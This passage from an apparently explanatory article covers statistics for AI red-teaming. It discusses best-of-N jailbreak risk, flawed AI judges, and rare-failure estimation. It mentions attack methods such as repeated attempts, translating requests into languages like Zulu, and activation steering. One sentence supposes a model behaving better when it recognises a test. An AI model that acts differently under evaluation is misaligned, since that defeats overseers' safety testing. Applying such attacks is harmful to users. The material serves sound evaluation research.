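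For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the majority of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. The majority of three responses agreed 95.1% of the time, and the majority of ten agreed 97.8% of the time. These figures are slightly too high because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses. A single response agreed with the majority of five responses at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Some of the disagreement comes from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

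Larsen concludes that testers should collect at least three responses per prompt. That is good advice for deciding which prompts a model refuses, but it isn't necessary for estimating an average failure rate. If a model fails on a prompt 30% of the time, a single response will make it look as if the model always fails on that prompt or never does. Over many such prompts, though, about 30% of the single responses will be failures, which is the correct rate. A tester who can collect 900 responses and has 900 suitable prompts will get a more precise average by using each prompt once than by using 300 of them three times.

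The majority label can also hide risk. If a model complies with a harmful request in 8 of 20 responses, the majority label is "refusal", but someone who asks twice has about a 64% chance of getting a harmful answer. Testers should therefore publish each prompt's failure rate, not just its majority label.

### What repeated attempts do to the risk

Two models can have the same 1% average failure rate on single attempts but fail on very different shares of requests when each request is repeated. If every request to the first model has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure on each attempt, then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of requests will cause at least one failure in 100 attempts. If 1% of requests to the second model always cause a failure and the rest never do, the share is still 1% after 100 attempts.

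In general, if θ is a request's chance of working on one attempt, the share of requests that work at least once in N independent attempts is

$$1 - \text{average of } (1-\theta)^N$$

The table adds an intermediate case, in which θ varies between requests according to a beta distribution. All three models fail 1% of the time on the first attempt.

| How the risk is spread | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
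|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of requests always work | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A model that is safer on a single attempt can be more dangerous against a persistent attacker. If an attacker repeats the same request six or more times, a model with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt is more likely to fail at least once than a model that always fails on 5% of requests and never on the others.

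Larsen's data suggest that real models are somewhere in between. Models fully complied at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt (13%). In a typical combination among those 454, the model complied about half the time.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, present a method called SABER for predicting the result from fewer attempts. It assumes that requests' risks follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the same assumption that the beta-binomial model makes about different models' failure rates. For large N, the share of requests that haven't yet worked is then approximately

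$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter a controls how quickly the share shrinks as attempts are added. It depends on how many requests have risks close to zero, since those are the ones still holding out after many attempts.

Feng and colleagues estimate a by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each request. In their preferred version, they then take the share of requests that failed on all n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^a to predict the share that would fail on all N. Suppose 60% of requests fail on all 100 attempts and a is 0.3. The predicted share failing on all 1,000 attempts is 60% × 0.1^0.3, or 30%, so 70% would succeed at least once. If a were 0.2 or 0.4, the predicted share succeeding at least once would be 62% or 76%.

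A simpler method takes each request's observed success rate as its true risk. This fails for requests with no successes, which it treats as perfectly safe. A request with a 0.5% risk per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of producing none in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, SABER was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the simpler method by 12.04. In one case, 92.6% of requests had worked after 1,000 attempts, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%. SABER's average error rose only to 2.9 points with 40 requests instead of 159.

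Nine of SABER's 12 predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points. In a safety test, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, so a developer should treat the prediction as a central estimate and plan for a somewhat higher risk.

These models were also much easier to break than a developer would want a new release to be. At least 72% of requests had worked after 1,000 attempts in each of the 12 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test how well SABER predicts when only a few requests ever work. SABER's formula implies that every request will eventually work, because a beta distribution gives no request a risk of exactly zero. If some requests can't succeed, the actual success rate will level off below 100% and SABER will predict too much risk at very large N. SABER also assumes that attempts on a request are independent and equally likely to work, which isn't true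 when an attacker learns from each response.

When no attempt works, the tester cannot estimate a but can still bound the risk by treating each request as one trial. If all 100 attempts fail for each of 159 independent requests, the upper bound on the share of similar requests that would work within 100 attempts is 1.9%. A request is at most ten times as likely to work in 1,000 independent attempts as in 100, so the upper bound for 1,000 attempts is 19%, whatever the distribution of risks.

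## When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far treat every verdict as correct. But the judge is often another AI model, because people can't read tens of thousands of responses. When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

### Small errors and rare failures

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will on average flag a share

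$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

of all responses. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of trials, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 trials there are about 100 failures, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless responses, or 999. The observed rate is therefore 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged responses are harmless.

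Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates rates on one side of a crossover point and understates them on the other. For failure rates, the crossover is f/(f + 1 − s). This is 9% for this judge, which overstates failure rates below 9% and understates those above it.

Some real judges have much higher false-positive rates. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for models that accept audio, compares an AI judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of 186 unsafe responses (98%) but also 43 of 314 safe ones (14%). In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless text on the same topic, such as why the request was dangerous. At that false-positive rate, a model that never failed would appear to fail 14% of the time.

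Testers can also miscalculate a judge's error rates. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge missed 9.6% of failures and had a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Those rates are 26 missed failures and 10 false alarms, each divided by all 270 responses checked. The missed failures should be divided by the number of real failures, and the false alarms by the number of harmless responses. The paper's other figures imply about 194 real failures and 76 harmless responses, so the judge got about 13% of each group wrong. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds, but with 13% error rates that is true only when more than about half of the responses are failures.

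### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the testers know s and f, they can solve the equation for p:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, (1.089% − 1%)/0.89 gives the true rate of 0.1%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction is very sensitive to f when failures are rare. If the testers believed f was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would estimate a failure rate of 0.21%. If they believed it was 1.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

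*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HIV testing. Twelve of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate study of the test's accuracy, one of 32 uninfected people had tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated infection rate to 2.4%, but without that single false positive the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%. The standard error of the 2.4% estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no infections to a rate of nearly 10%.

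With even fewer labels, the result can be meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels of one kind for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative estimate is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong or too uncertain, not that the model never fails.

### When the judge misses failures

A judge with no false positives can still make a model look safer than it is by missing failures. If the model fails with probability p and the judge misses 30% of failures, each trial has a 0.7p chance of producing a flag. After 300 trials without a flag, the 95% upper bound on 0.7p is 1%, so the bound on p is 1%/0.7, or about 1.4%. Lowering the bound on p to 1% would take a total of 427 trials without a flag.

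This assumes that the sensitivity is exactly 70%. If the testers estimated it from 20 known failures, of which the judge flagged 14, the true sensitivity could be as low as 46%. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each of the two estimates gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the failure rate.

### Why more trials don't help

A longer test measures q more precisely, but q isn't the failure rate. After a million trials, the judge in the first example would still report about 1.09%. Correcting the figure brings in uncertainty about the judge, which appears in the last two terms of the variance that Edwards and colleagues give:

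$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here n is the number of trials, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless responses and failures that people labelled to measure the judge's accuracy. Running more trials shrinks only the first term.

The table shows what is possible with 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen responses if the same judge (90% sensitivity, 1% false positives) also labels an unlimited number of trials. The last column uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate based on the difference between the judge's flag rates in the full test and in the sample, with a smaller adjustment for a worse judge.

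| True failure rate | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±2.5 points | ±1.1 | ±1.0 |
| 5% | ±1.4 | ±0.8 | ±0.7 |
| 1% | ±0.62 | ±0.72 | ±0.47 |
| 0.1% | ±0.20 | ±0.70 | ±0.19 |

The last row is a rough estimate, because 1,000 responses would contain only about one failure. But when the true failure rate is below about 1.4%, testers who use the Rogan-Gladen correction would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and counting failures in the human-labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem, though at 0.1% the judge barely improves the estimate.

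Asking the judge again doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 AI models grade the same essays several times and found that averaging a model's repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

### Certifying a model with an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a limit L. People and the judge both label a small dataset, which gives estimates of s and f, and the judge alone labels a large one.

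The judge would flag a share L′ = f + (s − f)L of the responses from a model exactly at the limit. The model passes if its flagged rate in the large dataset is below

$$L' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n} + \frac{L^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-L)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

The subtracted term allows for luck in both datasets. Suppose the limit is 5%, and people have labelled 30 failures and 1,000 harmless responses. If the judge flags 27 of the failures and 10 of the harmless responses, L′ is 5.45%. With 10,000 judge-labelled trials, the threshold is 4.69%, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 4.1%.

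The paper proves that the chance of passing a model at or above the limit is at most 5% plus an error term. That term shrinks as the large dataset and both groups of human labels grow, but the paper doesn't give its size. The protection is therefore approximate, and it may be poor when people have labelled few failures.

In one of the paper's examples, a toxicity classifier was wrong 41% of the time, against a limit of 30%. The judge's false-positive rate was estimated at 53% from one set of 25 human labels, and this raised the threshold enough for the classifier to pass. The estimate from another set of 25 was 0%, and the classifier failed, as it should have.

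The experiments covered simulated data, two collections of toxic comments and a set of safety labels for one model's responses. Unsafe models passed about 5% of the time, as intended. Acceptable models passed more often than with human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and less often when it was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the new test. A version of the test given the exact values of s and f did best, which suggests that much of the lost power comes from estimating the judge's error rates.

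With a large enough judge-labelled dataset, the noisy judge beats human labels alone when

$$(s-f)^2 > \frac{L^2 s(1-s)/p + (1-L)^2 f(1-f)/(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 0.75 when the limit is 5% and the true rate is 2.5%, so the judge is barely worth using. When the limit is 0.2% and the true rate is 0.1%, the right side is about 10, while the left side can never exceed 1. A judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 2,200 to be worth using there. According to the paper, its normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures.

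### When the judge treats two models differently

Suppose an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one fails 0.5% of the time. The judge catches 90% of failures from both, but wrongly flags 1% of the old model's harmless responses and 3% of the new one's, perhaps because the new model explains its refusals at length. The measured failure rates are then 1.9% for the old model and 3.4% for the new one. The safer model looks almost twice as dangerous, and running more trials only makes the false difference more statistically significant.

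Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on real biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two AI judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Estimating the judges' error rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about three times too much. These were knowledge questions, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests, so testers need human labels for each model they compare.

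Some evidence suggests that safety judges' accuracy also varies with the model being judged. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one judge agreed with human labels on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and on 58% of Gemma 27B's. Half the responses in the set were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The paper concludes that judges do little better than a coin flip, but people had labelled only responses that another AI judge had already flagged. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to hard cases.

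Of the 6,642 flagged responses, people rated 5,205 (78%) as harmless. Adding more judges may not help, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### One hundred answers to every request

False positives build up when testers try a request many times, because one false flag is enough to count the request as a success for the attacker. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and collected 100 answers to each. They counted the requests with at least one successful answer.

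| Judge | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with scoring instructions | 50% |
| Manual inspection | about 42% |

The keyword rule counts any answer with none of the listed refusal phrases as a success, even if the text is incoherent. If a rule wrongly flags 5% of answers independently, it will flag at least one of 100 answers for 99.4% of requests, even if the model never helps. A false-positive rate of only about 0.15% per answer would explain the gap between Qwen3's figure and the manual one.

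The manual figure is informal because it rests on one author's subjective judgement. Still, the repeated attempts probably exposed real failures too. With one answer per request, all three automated judges found no successes.

The choice of judge also changed which attack looked strongest. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases under the keyword rule, the highest rate of eight attacks, but in 2.7% under Qwen3, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

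### How to spend a labelling budget

Suppose testers have run 10,000 trials and can collect 1,000 human labels. They should first have two people independently label some of the same responses, using the test plan's definition of a failure. Borderline cases can be common. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses, including many chosen because automated judges disagreed on them. After the two settled their differences, 108 were still neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. The labelling form should also hide the judge's verdict, which could influence the labellers.

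The next step is to review every flagged response by hand. If the true rate is 0.1%, the judge from the first example will flag about 109 responses, of which about nine are real failures. Checking all of them removes the false positives, so the testers don't need to estimate f. If there are too many to check, the testers can review a random sample.

Hand review can't find the failures that the judge missed, so the testers also need to measure the judge's sensitivity. They could confirm 100 failures from earlier tests by hand and then run the judge on them. If it flags 90, its sensitivity is probably at least 82%. Combined with nine confirmed failures in 10,000 trials, this gives an upper bound of about 0.21% on the true failure rate. But that bound is only reliable if the new model's failures are as easy to spot as the old ones.

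To test that assumption, the testers should spend the remaining 791 labels on a random sample of unflagged responses. If the sample contains no failures, they can claim an upper bound of about 0.6% without assuming anything about sensitivity, and should report it alongside the 0.21% bound. If the sample contains even one failure, the best estimate is that the judge missed 12 or 13 in the whole test, more than the nine it caught. The testers should then drop the 0.21% bound and label more unflagged responses.

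When comparing two models, the testers should do all of this for each one and use the same version of the judge throughout, because a new version can have different error rates. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of judge version shifted the average essay score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Re-scoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts, so testers can catch some shifts early by regularly running the judge on a small labelled set.

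## Failures too rare to count

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 474,000. Few red-team tests come close to that size, but failure rates this low can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If one message in 1,000 were a harmful request of the kind tested, a model that failed on 1 in 100,000 of them would fail about 25 times a day.

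### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of flight-control software to occur less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded that testing can't measure the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year.

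In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much testing driverless cars would need. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

Neither field gave up on measurement. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK's Ministry of Defence, says that the available methods won't suit all software but are valuable for managing risk where they do.

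### How far a clean record should shift belief

Kaur asks how strongly a clean record favours a safer model over a less safe one. Suppose the less safe model has a true failure rate of p₁ and the safer one p₀. They pass n independent trials with probabilities (1−p₁)^n and (1−p₀)^n, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the safer model is 13.7 times as likely to get through 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, without a failure. A tester who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing such a clean record should now be 93% sure of the lower one. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record is only 1.3 times as likely for the safer model, and the tester should be 56% sure.

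The ratio depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester expected. At failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the expected numbers are 5.2 and 2.6, and the ratio is close to e raised to the difference between them. At the lower rates, both models would probably have had no failures anyway.

The table gives the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a given factor towards a model that fails half as often.

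| Failure rates compared | 2-fold shift | 10-fold shift | 100-fold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that one result can produce within a given budget. A budget of 100,000 prompts is too small for even a twofold shift if the less safe model fails less than about once in 72,000 trials and the safer one fails half as often. If the safer model never fails, the required number of trials is only halved.

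Nobody has good figures for the most dangerous categories of harm, such as help with biological weapons, so Kaur doesn't say that any particular harm is this rare. If a developer suspects that a harm is this rare, Kaur recommends stating in the report that test results with no failures can't show that the model is safe, and naming the other evidence the developer relies on.

Counting borderline answers as failures can make failures in a category common enough to measure. But the result then covers borderline and dangerous answers together, so to conclude anything about the dangerous ones, the tester has to know what share of the total they make up.

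### When one failure outweighs a clean record

People often assume that one failure tells them more than any number of passes. For a test of fixed size, that holds only when failures are rare. One failure in n trials has the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-1}$$

The first factor favours the less safe model, while the n − 1 passes favour the safer one. The table shows the outcome for 520 prompts when the safer model fails half as often.

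| Failure rate of the less safe model | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer model | 1.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the less safe model |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the less safe model |

A single failure and a clean record are equally strong evidence when the less safe model's failure rate is about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and the clean record is stronger above it. In the first two rows, a single failure still favours the safer model, because the less safe one would usually have failed more than once.

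A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, and no number of passes can disprove this. Kaur treats capability as a separate question and warns against comparing the strength of that proof with that of a clean record.

### Eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The suites' power to distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails half as often ranged from 15% to 59%, with AdvBench at 23%. When the less safe model failed 8% of the time, half the suites had enough power.

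The suites are better at bounding one model's failure rate. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate when a model passes every prompt, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

These figures reflect only the sizes of the suites, because Kaur assumed the failure rates and assumed that the prompts were independent. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too often, and the largest, SafetyBench, has 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Neither counts harmful answers to harmful requests. Kaur acknowledges these limits, and that the mathematics is elementary and dates back to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Other assumed rates would change the exact percentages,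 but the suites would still be large enough to detect failure rates of 1% and far too small to detect rates of 0.01%.

### The cost of a wrong decision

How large a shift the developer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Releasing then has the lower expected loss only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to L. If the odds were O before the test, the clean record has to lower them by a factor of more than L × O.

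With L = 100 and even starting odds, the developer needs to shift the odds 100-fold, which takes 915 clean trials for the 1% comparison and 92,097 for the 0.01% one. A developer who was already 90% sure that the model was acceptable needs an 11-fold shift, or 478 trials for the 1% comparison. The lower number is justified only if the developer had good reasons for that initial confidence, so the developer should publish them.

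The number of trials needed depends less on the stakes than on how rare the failure is. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 only doubles that number, because the shift grows exponentially with the number of trials. A failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials.

### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula works for any attack if p₁ and p₀ are replaced by its success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. In Kaur's example of a campaign with success rates of 90% and 10%, one clean run shifts the odds ninefold toward acceptable, and three independent clean runs shift them 729-fold. With fixed prompts that have failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a ninefold shift takes about 4,400 clean trials.

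A campaign with success rates of 99% and 97% would look more impressive in a report, but one clean run shifts the odds only threefold.

The developer measured the campaign's success rate on models known to be unsafe, and the tested model may also be harder to catch than those. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate is too high for it, and a clean run is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. Failures that are ten times rarer usually take ten times as many trials to find. Kaur considers it an open question whether attacks that adapt to the model can avoid this increase.

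### Sampling where failures cluster

If failures are concentrated in a small part of the prompt pool, testers can run more trials there and correct for it afterwards. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is about a certain topic, and a model fails on 10% of those prompts and on no others. Its true failure rate is 0.01%, so a tester drawing prompts at random would need about 500,000 trials to see 50 failures. A tester who knew about the topic could expect 50 failures in only 1,000 trials by taking half the prompts from it. The topic is then 500 times as common in the test as in the pool, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The 50 failures add up to 0.1 in 1,000 trials, which gives the correct rate of 0.01%.

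This is importance sampling. In general, if a prompt x has probability p(x) in the pool and q(x) in the test, the estimate from n trials is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use an algorithm to find where the failures are. They tested three small models on school maths problems made from templates, with about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were spread very unevenly. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The algorithm starts with random versions of a problem, identifies which names and numbers occur in the failures, and makes those more common in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes some of the original distribution back in so that no version becomes too unlikely to appear.

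The method did best with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where it needed 156 times fewer trials than random sampling for an equally narrow interval. The majority of 16 answers decided each of those trials. With the majority of four, the reduction on the same template was only 6%. Majority voting removes scattered errors and leaves systematic ones, which are easier to target. Across all 17 combinations of model and template, with the largest number of votes and the least mixing, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold. Testers should expect a smaller reduction in red-team trials, which usually depend on a single answer.

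"Five nines" means a failure rate of 0.001%, but Kim and colleagues mostly measured rates well above that. The algorithm needs failures to learn from, so if a round has none, the next round uses the same distribution. For templates with no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues report the ordinary exact bound.

Importance sampling can also miss failures outside the prompts it concentrates on. Suppose the model in the first example also fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts about other topics, which doubles its true rate to 0.02%. The 500 trials on other topics have a 95% chance of showing no failure, and the tester will then probably report about 0.01%, half the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, the trials show one failure. It counts as two because other topics are half as common in the test as in the pool, so the estimate jumps to 0.21%. The estimate is correct on average but wrong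 in almost every individual test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that produces the output and gives an estimate of zero.

### Approaching a failure in steps

A tester who has seen no failures may still be able to learn from near misses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. The method runs a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, makes variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold each time. The probability of the final result is the product of the probabilities of the steps. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, and 10% of the remaining group pass each of the next three, the overall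 probability is 1 in 10,000, although no step involved an event rarer than 1 in 10.

The method needed as few as 200 trials and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their weights. But it depends on a score, such as length, that rises gradually towards the failure. A model that refuses firmly until one particular phrase makes it comply produces no near misses for the method to follow.

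The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, which turns random numbers into strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities changed substantially with the distribution. They present the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests to five open models, 10,000 times per model. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

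To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, and sample answers from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

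Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by retraining the model to produce the rare event. They tested this on two small models and more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In one group of events, all rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. If the estimate was one in 100 million, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion.

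Both methods require access to the model's weights, and both can miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. If the altered model fails often, but rarely in the way the original model most commonly fails, the estimate will usually be too low.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by sampling only from the original model. They pause it partway through many answers, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. The estimate is correct on average however they choose which answers to copy. But if they choose badly, most runs will still contain no failures and give an estimate of zero.

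An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to get around refusals, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest new one.

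### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt will be when users send many more prompts than the testers did. SABER, a related method, instead predicts the effect of more attempts on the same requests.

They first measure each test prompt's probability of producing the harmful behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n prompts. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n

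$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c}$$

They estimate the constants C and c from the ten riskiest test prompts and extend the line. In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 works at least once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 works at least once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4, and each further tenfold increase should do the same.

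| Number of prompts | Probability that the riskiest one works |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

In the main experiment, an AI model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were much larger than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

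To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, though many other answers would have been just as harmful. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers repeatedly, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would work in more than half of attempts. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling can estimate the total probability of all harmful answers instead. They used it on a random 30% of several thousand reworded requests to forecast the worst of the full set. They seem to have split the set by wording. If so, nearly every original request had wordings in both parts, and the forecasts weren't tested on new requests.

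Jones and colleagues assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the test is large enough to show how the tail behaves. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including the trick, and if it doesn't, nobody could infer the trick from the ten riskiest prompts. Among 100,000 real prompts, the trick has an 86% chance of appearing at least once.

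### Certified bounds

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate a lower bound on a model's chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, with no sampling error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The algorithm searches the tree of possible answers, starting with the branches most likely to become harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. If it finds two, with probabilities of 1 in 10 million and 3 in 10 million, the model's chance of a harmful answer to that prompt is at least 4 in 10 million.

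The search showed that Llama 3.2 3B, when asked for bomb ingredients, had at least a 6 in 10 million chance of naming one of three listed chemicals. Plain sampling with the same 1,000-token budget gave an interval from 0 to 4.9%. That budget covers only about 73 short answers, so plain sampling had almost no chance of finding a failure.

The certified figure is a lower bound, so it can prove that a model fails more often than a developer is willing to accept, but not that the model is safe. If the search covers the wrong branches, the bound is zero or close to it, however dangerous the rest of the tree is. Getting an upper bound from the same search would require finding harmless answers whose probabilities add up to nearly 100%, and there are far too many possible answers for that. The bound also applies to a single prompt and, like every other method here, depends on the judge, which in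 this experiment was a list of chemical names.

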